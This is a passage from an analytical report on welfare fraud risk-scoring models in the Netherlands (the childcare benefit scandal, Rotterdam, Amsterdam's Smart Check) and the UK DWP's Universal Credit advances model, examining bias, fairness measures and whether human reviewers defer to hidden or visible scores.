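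Nationality is somewhat relevant to entitlement, because a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, only for whether the parent was Dutch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that the department could have used less intrusive data, and that the nationality indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) called its use racial profiling.

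The tax authority told the regulator in writing that the officials who check applications do not know why the system selects a case. They had the file and knew that its score was high. Selection could delay payment, and the official usually asked the parent for documents, then released the money with any arrears if the documents were satisfactory. Because officials did not know whether the distance to the childcare centre or the parent's nationality had raised the score, they could not ask a targeted question or object to an irrelevant indicator.

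Parents fared worse, as the tax authority often did not answer when they asked which information was wrong or which document was missing, according to Amnesty International. The opaque scores explain only part of this, because an official who had checked a file would know which documents were missing.

Even the tax authority's own statements about its model were unreliable. In July 2017 it told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select childcare benefit applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the department's director said this statement had been incorrect or incomplete.

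### How much of the harm came from the model

Accounts of the scandal differ on how much to blame the model. Amnesty International's press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as a result of the algorithm, while the full report describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, wrote in its account of Rotterdam's model that it remained unclear how large a role the childcare model had played, but its later article, *The Limits of Ethical AI*, gives an algorithm "a leading role".

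The narrower account seems closer to the truth, given the number of manual checks. At 100 applications a month, the model would have produced about 7,200 referrals in six years. The tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an article by journalists from Lighthouse, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Even if every referral had led to a false accusation against a different parent, the model would account for only about a fifth of those parents. This ceiling is rough because the monthly figure comes from one employee's description of the list, and the number of checks may have varied.

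The repayment rules caused much of the damage, regardless of how a family came under suspicion. A parliamentary inquiry examined them in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, which Amnesty International draws on heavily. The tax authority could reclaim the entire benefit and stop future payments because of a missing signature on the childcare contract or a late payment of the parent's share of the cost. A parent who had received €15,000 and was €300 short on their share could owe the full €15,000. Poorer parents often owed more because the benefit had covered more of their costs.

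The tax authority then used a second automatic rule. If it had labelled a parent a fraudster and the parent had received more than €10,000 in a year, or owed more than €3,000, it assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking. These parents lost the right to repay in instalments. The rule was a shortcut for deciding thousands of requests for payment plans and was unrelated to the risk score.

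A more accurate model would not have protected these families. The model was designed to detect incorrect applications, and an application with a missing signature was incorrect. The referral would have counted as a hit, and the official would have been right to find an error, but under the tax authority's interpretation of the law, the family owed thousands of euros for it.

Officials had some discretion, but it could make matters worse. According to Amnesty International, a civil servant who reviewed a high-scoring application could label the parent a fraudster however minor the error. The tax authority also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to treat doubtful cases as fraud.

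Parents could also come under suspicion through group investigations. In 2013 the tax authority set up a team to pursue "facilitators", people or organisations that arranged benefit fraud for others. Politicians had been demanding tougher action, especially after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. The team often investigated childcare organisations, which led it to examine the parents who used them.

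Human investigators used nationality here too, and more directly than the model did. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found a July 2013 request for monthly figures on the nationality of all applicants, intended to reveal any sudden increase within one group. In two investigations, staff requested data on everyone with a particular nationality. The regulator judged this use discriminatory as well. It could not establish how often staff had run the monthly search, because an employee had deleted the results.

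### Rotterdam: 315 inputs and the caseworker's opinion

The evidence about Rotterdam's model is more direct, because journalists could run the model. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model file, its source code and the training data after nearly two years of requests and negotiations. Officials had refused to release the training data, but had accidentally left them in the code of a web page containing charts.

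The consulting firm Accenture built the first version of the model, which Rotterdam began using in 2017 to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. The city took over development in 2018 and retrained the model each year. Lighthouse tested the version from 2020 and 2021. It was a gradient boosting machine, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Rotterdam's model added up the results of 500 trees, each with up to nine questions, to produce a score between 0 and 1.

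The city treated the top 10 per cent as high risk and investigated an average of about 1,000 people a year based on their scores. That is only about 3 per cent of all recipients, so a high score seems to have made a person eligible for investigation without guaranteeing one. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others' homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes to find out who lived there.

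The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, the length of the person's last relationship and about 20 measures of language. Fifty-four of the inputs were caseworkers' own judgements, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), the article Lighthouse produced with WIRED. A caseworker might record that someone's clothes were unsuitable for a job application, or that they were bad at persuading others.

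The model recorded free-text comments as a 1 if the caseworker had written anything and a 0 if the field was empty. "Shows desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as "shows no desire to achieve results". The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the fraud model would use their notes. Lighthouse found that people with weak Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude". For a hypothetical migrant worker, leaving these fields empty slightly raised the risk score.

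The journalists' example shows how much a caseworker's opinion could matter. They began with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam, who ranked 16,815th on a list where higher numbers meant more risk and the danger zone began at about 27,000. Changing him to an Arabic speaker who spoke no Dutch moved him up 3,396 places. Putting him in a shared flat in a mostly migrant neighbourhood moved him up another 5,245, to 25,456, which was still below the danger zone. When the journalists added a caseworker's doubt that he would find a job, he moved up 3,290 more places and entered the danger zone.

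An investigator who opened this man's file might have taken the caseworker's doubt as support for the score, even though that doubt had helped to produce the score. Insurance models trained on adjusters' suspicions have a similar problem, but here the caseworker's opinion was also a direct input to the model.

### Who scored highly, and how often the model was right

Lighthouse compared groups in two ways. It first compared the scores of real people in the training data, such as parents and people without children. It then made two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic, for example with everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and scored both. The second test isolates the effect of the characteristic, although it can create unlikely people, such as a pensioner with a toddler.

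Parents were about twice as likely as people without children to score in the top tenth. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share above the top-tenth threshold was only 1.09 times the normal 10 per cent. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics common among parents, such as having been in a long relationship. In the test for gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold. With all the language inputs changed together, people who struggled with Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score above it as people who spoke Dutch well. People with money problems were more than twice as likely as others to score above it.

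Being young raised a person's risk score more than any other characteristic, but the training data included only 52 people under 27. This age group made up nearly 7 per cent of Rotterdam's welfare recipients, so a representative training set of the same size would have included about 880. The large increase in young people's scores may therefore have reflected little more than the circumstances of those 52 people.

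Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. In random checks, the city had found a breach of the rules in about 21 per cent of cases. If the 50 per cent refers to the hit rate, investigators would find a breach in about 32 of every 100 cases the model selected, and the other 68 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the city's performance chart for Lighthouse, called the model "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh given the 50 per cent improvement, but with a perfect model, investigators would have found a breach in all 100 cases.

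Rotterdam refused to release the outcomes of investigations, so Lighthouse could compare groups' scores but could not tell whether parents or young people broke the rules more often than others. The training data could not show this either, because the 12,707 people in them came from random checks, anonymous tips and campaigns against particular groups, such as all men in one postcode. If most of the men had come from random checks and most of the women from tips, women would have looked more dishonest even if both sexes broke the rules equally often.

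Rotterdam did some random checks, which many organisations lack, but it mixed their results with those of its other checks when training the model. It also had code to test whether certain groups were over-represented among high scores, but told Lighthouse that it had run similar tests instead. In 2021 the city's audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* that nobody could trace the ethical choices behind the model, and that welfare recipients could not properly see what part it had played in an invitation to an interview. The audit office also found that Rotterdam did not evaluate whether its algorithms worked better than older methods.

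The city suspended the model that year. By January 2023, it was assessing the privacy risks of a pilot for a successor (Gemeente Rotterdam, *Ontwikkeling algoritme heronderzoeken (Pilotfase)*, 2023). Gemeente.nu, a news site for local government, described a second report by the audit office as considerably milder than the first.

### Smart Check: a model that staff could read

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. A caseworker already looked at every welfare application and sent suspicious ones to the city's investigators. In more than half of the resulting investigations, the city found nothing wrong. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases by having a model take over this first selection. One internal document predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

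The designers chose an explainable boosting machine, an interpretable model that learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. In its basic form, it computes

log-odds = baseline + f₁(assets) + f₂(number of addresses) + …

where each f is one of the curves, and the logistic formula from the first section turns the total into a score between 0 and 1. Such a model can also include terms for pairs of inputs.

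Suppose an application has a baseline of −0.4, to which the model adds 0.5 for the applicant's assets, 0.3 for the number of addresses and −0.1 for an earlier benefit. The total of 0.3 gives a score of 0.57, just above Smart Check's cut-off of 0.56. Without the addresses, the score would be 0.50 and the application would not be referred. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer with the real ones could likewise see that the addresses had raised the score above the cut-off, and check them first.

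Smart Check had 15 inputs, such as assets, income, housing and earlier benefits, compared with 315 in Rotterdam's model. Amsterdam left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. It made some of these choices after talks with the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates.

The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, describes three stages of human review. An enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation. If it did, another investigated it, and an employee in a different department made the final decision. Staff could see which data had led to the flag, and received training and written instructions on avoiding automation bias. They could also send an unflagged application for investigation.

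### Correcting the bias before launch

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. In 2022 it tested the model on applications from the previous year, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality about 30 per cent more often than Dutch nationals. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one, and men 14 per cent more often than women.

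These comparisons depend on which measure of fairness is used. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives several measures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flagged, among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
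| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures. It disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants' applications were more likely to be mistaken.

No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across the two groups. The percentages imply that the staff who labelled the sample judged about 47 per cent of the Dutch applications to deserve investigation, against about 60 per cent of the others. When two groups differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

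To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data. Suppose the data contain 100 Western and 100 non-Western applicants, of whom 40 and 60 respectively deserved investigation. Giving the 60 non-Western applicants who deserved investigation a weight of five-sixths each, and the other 40 a weight of one and a quarter, makes both sets count as 50. Reversing the weights does the same for the Western applicants. Nationality then no longer predicts the outcome in the training data, so inputs that correlate with nationality are less useful to the model.

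In the city's tests, this correction removed most of the difference in wrongful flags by nationality. The model also appeared 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the correction widened the gap on the last measure in the table and worsened an existing bias against full-time parents, which the city had not checked for.

Amsterdam also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, the opposite of the original model's bias.

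### The pilot

The city piloted Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023. The register gives the pilot's dates as April to July, while Lighthouse Reports gives them as June to August. Smart Check flagged more applications for investigation than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and its hit rate barely differed from theirs.

The bias had also changed direction. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch people more often than others.

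A badly set cut-off probably explains the extra investigations. More than half the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people. If 7 per cent is roughly the true share, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on evenly balanced data corresponds to a probability of only about 9 per cent, by the correction described in the first section. A similar imbalance in Rotterdam's training data did less damage because the city selected people by rank. Amsterdam used a fixed cut-off, so inflated scores led to more referrals. Lighthouse thought a higher cut-off could easily have fixed this.

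The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 of the men and 122 of the women. That is 22 per cent more women than men, but a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated both sexes equally. The result also depends on how staff judged the flagged applications. If they cleared women more readily than men with similar files, the model would appear to have wrongly flagged more women.

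The comparison with caseworkers was also uncontrolled. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse, however, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city could compare the pilot's results only with earlier ones. In a better design, caseworkers and the model would have selected independently from the same applications, and investigators would have checked both selections without knowing which was the model's.

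### Why Amsterdam stopped

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city shelved the project completely in autumn 2024, having spent an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte. In September 2025, its entry in the Algorithm Register still stated that the model was better than a staff member at identifying applications worth investigating.

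The project's manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about 12 more months of testing. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, pointed out that stopping meant returning to selection by caseworkers, which was also biased. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why the city held the model to a higher standard than its staff, whose bias it had made no systematic attempt to correct. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the process, but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

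Critics had objected before the city had any results. The Participation Council wrote in March 2022 that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could still hide discrimination against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes. More fundamentally, he rejected using past behaviour to predict what citizens would do. He suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

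Hilde Weerts, who researches algorithmic fairness, says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that discrimination only really becomes measurable once it has occurred, so testing beforehand cannot rule it out. Amnesty International goes further and calls for a ban on risk profiling by public authorities in social security, law enforcement and migration.

Berkers and Chen are right that ending the pilot did not end the bias, and a year with a higher cut-off might have produced a useful model. But the argument for Smart Check was that it would lead to fewer investigations and more finds, and the pilot produced neither. To learn whether it could repair the model, the city would have had to keep investigating real applicants. De Zwart's objection does not depend on the pilot and would apply equally to a model with perfectly balanced errors.

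### Whether a visible reason would have exposed the fault

A childcare benefit official who could see the points for each indicator would quickly have found the one for nationality, which was a separate item on the scorecard. The official could then have asked what being Dutch had to do with whether a parent had paid for childcare. Staff might have done nothing (a later section describes experiments that test how far Dutch civil servants defer to such scores), but they would have had a specific fault to report. The regulator began to investigate only after a tip in 2017, four years after the model came into use.

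Giving officials reasons for the scores would not have helped with the repayment rules. Officials already knew that a family could lose its entire benefit over a missing signature, and the injustice was in applying that rule.

A list of reasons would have exposed only some of the faults in Rotterdam's model. A caseworker who learned that an empty comment field had raised someone's score would have seen that this made no sense. But being under 27 could have seemed a plausible reason for suspicion. A feature attribution would have shown how many points it added, but not that the training data contained only 52 people of that age. The model's 500 decision trees would also have been hard to summarise, because being a man could raise one person's score and lower another's.

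Smart Check gave staff reasons they could understand, based on inputs that mostly had an obvious connection with welfare. An employee could confirm that an applicant had several past addresses and find nothing wrong with the model's explanation, even though the cut-off was too low. Staff could have noticed this by counting how many referrals they sent back, but only after handling many cases.

Among applicants who did not need investigation, the original model flagged 44 per cent of non-Dutch people and 26 per cent of Dutch people. Employees who tallied referrals by nationality could reasonably have concluded that the model was too hard on Dutch people instead, because 40 per cent of the flags on Dutch applicants were mistaken, against 33 per cent of those on everyone else. To calculate how often the model wrongly flagged each group, the city's analysts needed the applications it had not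 flagged, along with each applicant's nationality, which Smart Check left out of its inputs to avoid discrimination.

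## United Kingdom benefits: reviewers who are not shown the score

Amsterdam showed its staff the reasons for each flag so that they could question them. By contrast, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not tell staff who review requests for Universal Credit advances what the risk score is, or that a model chose the case. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age. When a new claimant asks for an advance payment, the model scores the request and sends the riskiest ones to a reviewer. Some low-scoring requests go into the same queue.

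Hiding the score from reviewers guards against automation bias. But reviewers can still infer that a case scored highly from the fact that they received it, as the Dutch investigators with their "clean slate" could. Mixing in low-scoring cases makes that inference less reliable.

### What a reviewer can infer from receiving a case

In the first section's worked example, 400 of an insurer's 2,000 high-scoring claims were fraudulent, as were 600 of the other 98,000. Suppose a reviewer who knows how the insurer chooses claims for the queue opens a file and finds an undated repair bill. Such bills are four times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones, and the score did not take them into account.

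| Queue of 2,000 claims | Frauds in the queue | Chance of fraud before opening the file | Chance after finding the bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All high-scoring | 400 | 20% | 50% |
| 1,000 high-scoring, 1,000 low-scoring | 206 | 10% | 31% |
| 200 high-scoring, 1,800 low-scoring | 51 | 3% | 9% |

In the first queue, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 4, and the bill raises them to even. In the second queue, honesty is still more likely than fraud after the same bill, so the reviewer has more reason to keep looking.

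With an even mix, investigators spend half their time on 1,000 low-scoring claims that contain about six frauds, when another 1,000 high-scoring claims would have contained 200. The insurer could still review all 2,000 high-scoring claims, but only with twice the staff. A small control sample takes little time and gives some idea of how many frauds the score misses, but it hardly changes what the reviewer can infer. With 100 low-scoring claims in the queue, the starting chance of fraud falls only from 20 to 19 per cent.

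Hiding the score can deprive reviewers of important information. With the undated bill, the chance of fraud is 50 per cent for a high-scoring claim but only about 2 per cent for a low-scoring one. A reviewer who knows only that the queue is an even mix of the two will put both at 31 per cent. That estimate is somewhat too low for the first claimant and far too high for the second, who is in the queue only to make the review fairer to other people.

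The mix also works only if reviewers know about it. A reviewer who believes that every case in the queue has been flagged will start from 20 per cent whatever the queue contains, at least until they have seen a long run of clean files.

### The algorithm that Foxglove challenged

In 2021 Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns and brings legal cases over technology, and the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People began investigating a DWP algorithm that they suspected of unfairly singling out disabled people for fraud investigations. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* sets out what they had learned after three years. The algorithm gives each benefit claimant a risk score. Caseworkers receive a randomised mix of high- and low-scoring cases and do not see the scores. The caseworker appears to decide what happens to the claim. DWP told them that the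 score was "not used to inform or influence any other fraud and error activity".

Foxglove's closing account does not name the system. It is most likely the "General Matching Service", the subject of Foxglove's original legal letter, but the account's description does not fit that service well. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examines 51 freedom of information requests to DWP. In one answer, DWP said that the General Matching Service looks into "compliance mismatches", which may come from a customer's or an official's mistake and can lead to a fraud investigation elsewhere. This sounds like comparing records, and the answer does not mention scores or random mixing. Either the service does more than this answer disclosed, or DWP's replies to Foxglove concerned another system.

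The other system does not appear to be the Universal Credit advances model, although both have hidden scores and a mixed queue. The advances model scores requests for one type of payment rather than everyone on a benefit, and DWP said it went live in May 2022, after Foxglove had begun its investigation. Evidence about one system should therefore not be used to fill gaps in the evidence about the other.

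Foxglove concluded that, to the best of its knowledge, the algorithm was not causing the unfair targeting of disabled people. Its findings support only the narrower conclusion that a hidden score cannot sway a caseworker's verdict. If a high score makes a review more likely, the score still influences who is reviewed. If disabled people tend to score higher, they would then face more reviews, however impartial the caseworkers were. Ruling this out would require the share of high-scoring cases among the cases sent for review and a breakdown of scores by disability, and Foxglove gives neither.

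### How staff review requests for advances

The first Universal Credit payment can take up to six weeks to arrive. Claimants who cannot wait may ask for an advance of up to the amount of that payment, which they repay from later payments. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment before paying a benefit advance. After applications moved online, the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, reported about 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million. As part of its response, DWP trained a model on the outcomes of past advances to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent.

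DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), states that the employee reviewing a request for an advance receives no risk rating and does not learn that the model referred the request. The employee reviews "all available and relevant information" and approves or declines the request. A claimant whose request is declined can make another, and the underlying claim for Universal Credit continues separately. The median delay was one day for requests that the model referred and an employee approved, whereas DWP made same-day payments for requests that no control had picked out.

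DWP also sends reviewers a random sample of low-risk requests, to guard against confirmation bias and to look for fraud the model missed. It combines these "in equal proportions" with a random sample of high-risk requests and compares the combined sample with the model's referrals. Reviewers found fraud 2.9 times as often among the referrals as in the combined sample.

"Equal proportions" probably means that DWP took the same percentage of each group, say 1 per cent of the high-risk requests and 1 per cent of the low-risk ones, so that the sample resembles requests as a whole. It cannot mean that half the sample was high-risk requests, because the sample's fraud rate would then be at least half the high-risk rate, and the ratio could not exceed 2.

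DWP does not publish how often reviewers reject the model's referrals, but on that reading the ratio gives a rough idea. DWP estimated fraud and error at no more than £60 million of the £0.8 billion it advanced, or 7.5 per cent. If reviewers rejected about that share of the representative sample, they rejected at most about 22 per cent of the model's referrals. This estimate is crude, because it treats a share of money as a share of requests and leaves out fraud that DWP had already stopped. Still, reviewers probably approve most of the model's referrals. Staff who rubber-stamped the referrals by rejecting 90 per cent of them would also have had to reject about 31 per cent of the representative sample, which is hard to reconcile with DWP's estimate of fraud and error.

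It is unknown how much of this is due to the blind design. DWP has not published how many control cases reviewers receive, and it has not compared these reviewers with others who could see the score. A trial on phishing reports, covered in a later section, does include a blind group. Currie and Spring learned from DWP's answers to information requests that random samples of lower-risk cases go to caseworkers without their knowledge. If that means the caseworkers do not know such cases exist, the control sample can be used to evaluate the model but will do little to make reviewers less suspicious.

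### 7,000 rejected requests

Schofield (2025), DWP's most senior civil servant, told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years. In that time, reviewers had rejected about 7,000 requests it identified as high-risk, or roughly 2,300 a year. The direct saving was therefore at most about £710 per rejection. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, asked DWP whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, and DWP did not say.

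DWP's case for the model relies more on fraud it may have prevented indirectly. According to the fairness assessment, the model contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of advances fraud. Schofield gave estimates of £20 million to £85 million for 2021–22 and £0 to £60 million for 2024–25. These ranges overlap, and both use a wider definition of fraud than the National Audit Office did. If the model went live in May 2022, it also cannot explain any fall up to 2021–22. The new checks may have deterred some fraudsters, but DWP introduced several at once and nobody has separated their effects.

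Schofield also wrote that DWP has no formal random enquiry programme to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. This is odd, because the random control sample is a representative set of requests that staff have reviewed, which is most of what such a programme would need. The sample may be too small, or a quick review before payment may be too shallow to count as a measurement. In either case, the sample would also be a weak basis for the claim that the model is 2.9 times better than random selection.

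### Comparing referrals with rejections

If a model refers one group more often than another, the model may be biased, or fraud may be more common among that group's requests. DWP tries to tell which is true by comparing two ratios. The first is how likely a group's requests are to be referred, relative to a comparison group. The second is how likely those referrals are to end in rejection, which DWP counts as a correct referral.

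If one group really has twice as much fraud as another, an accurate model will refer its claims about twice as often, and reviewers will reject the same share of referred claims in both groups. If the model refers the group more often without a matching difference in fraud, the extra referrals will mostly be honest people's claims, and reviewers will reject a smaller share. The figures below cover April 2024 to March 2025.

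| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
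| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model failed most clearly with older claimants. It referred people aged 45 and over more often than those aged 35 to 44, and those referrals were less often correct. (Trendall puts the start of this pattern at 35, but people aged 35 to 44 are the comparison group.) The figure of 49 for the over-65s is based on only 0.1 per cent of the data, because people of that age can get Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances. DWP conceded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" and said it would retrain it.

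DWP was too generous in passing the model on couples. It did so because both of their ratios are below 1 and so point in the same direction. But the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. Relative to the comparison group, this hit rate is worse than the one for people aged 55 to 65, which DWP treated as a problem.

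Non-UK nationals show the opposite pattern. The model referred them more than twice as often as UK nationals, but reviewers rejected almost the same share of both groups' referrals, and the small difference was not statistically significant. By the test's logic, the extra referrals were justified, although DWP listed nationality among the disparities it hoped to reduce. Honest foreign claimants are still checked more than twice as often as honest UK claimants. DWP points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a high rate among requests in a foreigner's name does not show that foreigners commit more fraud.

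Even with perfect reviewers, the test can mislead because it compares averages. Suppose the model refers every request with at least a 10 per cent chance of fraud. In one group, half the referrals have a 90 per cent chance of fraud and half have a 10 per cent chance, while in the other group all have a 20 per cent chance. The hit rates are 50 and 20 per cent, though the model applied the same standard to everyone. Comparing the cases just above the cut-off in each group is more revealing.

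### How deferential reviewers hide a model's bias

The test relies on reviewers to judge which referrals were correct. Suppose 10,000 UK nationals and 10,000 non-UK nationals ask for advances, and both groups contain the same amount of fraud. The model refers 200 of the first group and 454 of the second, which is the ratio DWP found. Each set of referrals contains 40 frauds, so the model is biased. The table shows the results the test would give if reviewers always caught the frauds but treated honest people differently.

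| What reviewers do with honest people's requests | UK referrals rejected | Non-UK referrals rejected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approve all of them | 20% | 9% | 0.44 |
| Reject half of them | 60% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Reject all of them | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Approve all UK ones, reject one in eight non-UK ones | 20% | 20% | 1.01 |

Careful reviewers expose the bias in the first row. The more reviewers defer to the referral, the closer the ratio gets to 1, so the model looks fairer even as more honest people lose their advance. If reviewers refuse every referred request, the ratio is 1 and any model passes.

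Blind review therefore helps the test as well as the claimant. If reviewers rejected every case they received, they would reject control cases just as often, and the 2.9 figure would be close to 1. General deference is also unlikely to explain the nationality result, because it would require far more rejections than the rough ceiling of 22 per cent allows.

The possibility in the last row of the table is harder to rule out. Reviewers who are not shown the score still see the rest of the file, which may show that a claimant is foreign. They might be stricter with foreign claimants, or recent arrivals might find it harder to produce the right documents at short notice. Wrongly rejecting only one in eight honest non-UK claimants would be enough to make a biased model look fair.

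Hiding the score also doesn't make the reviewer's verdict independent of the model. DWP trained the model on the outcomes of earlier requests, so if those outcomes include its staff's rejections, the model has been trained to flag the kinds of requests that staff reject. The insurance scores trained on adjusters' referrals have the same problem. When DWP refuses an advance, the person's Universal Credit claim goes ahead separately, so DWP could partly check its reviewers' verdicts by counting how many people whose advance it refused as fraudulent later proved to be entitled to the benefit.

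DWP cannot run the test for most groups because it requires equality data for at least 70 per cent of a group before it will analyse that group, and too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions. Age was the only legally protected characteristic it could examine, which leaves out race, sex and disability as the law defines it. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

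### The case for secrecy, and the reply

DWP withholds details because it believes fraudsters would use them to get past the model. It has some grounds for this, since in 2019 it found people sharing advice on social media about how to commit advances fraud. Someone who knew which answers lowered the score could give those answers.

DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds 17 fields under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects the prevention and detection of crime. The withheld fields include the model's architecture, its training data, the number of requests it handles and its name, although the name appears in the record's title. The only entry for the training that staff need is "N/A".

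When DWP released an earlier fairness analysis in 2024, it blacked out the age groups, and officials said this was to stop people from gaming the system, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. A year later DWP published its results by age. These also give some indication of the model's scale, which the later record withholds. The ratio of 49.24 between the referral rates for over-65s and people aged 35 to 44 means that the model referred at most about 2 per cent of requests from the younger group, because the rate for over-65s cannot exceed 100 per cent.

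Getting documents from DWP has also taken persistence. Currie and Spring found that DWP fully answered seven of the 51 requests and partly answered 24. In four cases it released documents only after the requester complained to the information regulator, while others who had asked for the same documents got nothing. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk* reports that DWP went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret.

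Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that the transparency record uses exemptions taken from freedom of information law but omits the right to complain about their use, so departments risk "marking their own homework". She also questioned whether the tool is proportionate given such small savings. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had earlier found that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*.

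The argument about gaming is strongest for the model's inputs and cut-off. It is weak for the number of referrals, the share that reviewers reject and the size of the control sample, because knowing these would not help a fraudster decide what to write on a form. An outsider would also need these figures to judge the human review that DWP calls its "ultimate safeguard".

One alternative is to show the secret material to a trusted inspector. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens living in the UK, visited DWP and saw classified information. The IMA accepted in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that nationality "or similar" was not a risk factor in the model, and closed the matter. This does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often. Amsterdam's model did not use nationality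 either, but it flagged foreign applicants more often until the city corrected it.

DWP promised to publish an assessment of the model's effectiveness in 2026, with details of the retraining. It wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about this in July, and the committee published the letter in September (DWP, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions*, 2026). The following month, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures and said that DWP does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is consistent with the advances model only because that model's referrals go first to an employee who decides about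 a payment.

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that in November 2026 DWP was testing another model, to choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, and again said that staff would make all the decisions. A mixed queue could burden claimants more in these reviews. An honest person whom DWP picks as a control case for an advance typically waits an extra day, but one it picks for a full review may have to prove their entitlement to the whole benefit.

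## Do reviewers defer to a risk score? Experiments and deployment studies

Hiding a risk score from reviewers, as the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does, makes sense if people who see a score tend to defer to it. Researchers have tested whether they do in survey experiments and in offices where staff work with scores every day. Much of the best evidence from offices comes from US child protection, where staff use scores to help decide which reports of abuse to investigate.

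### What would count as automation bias

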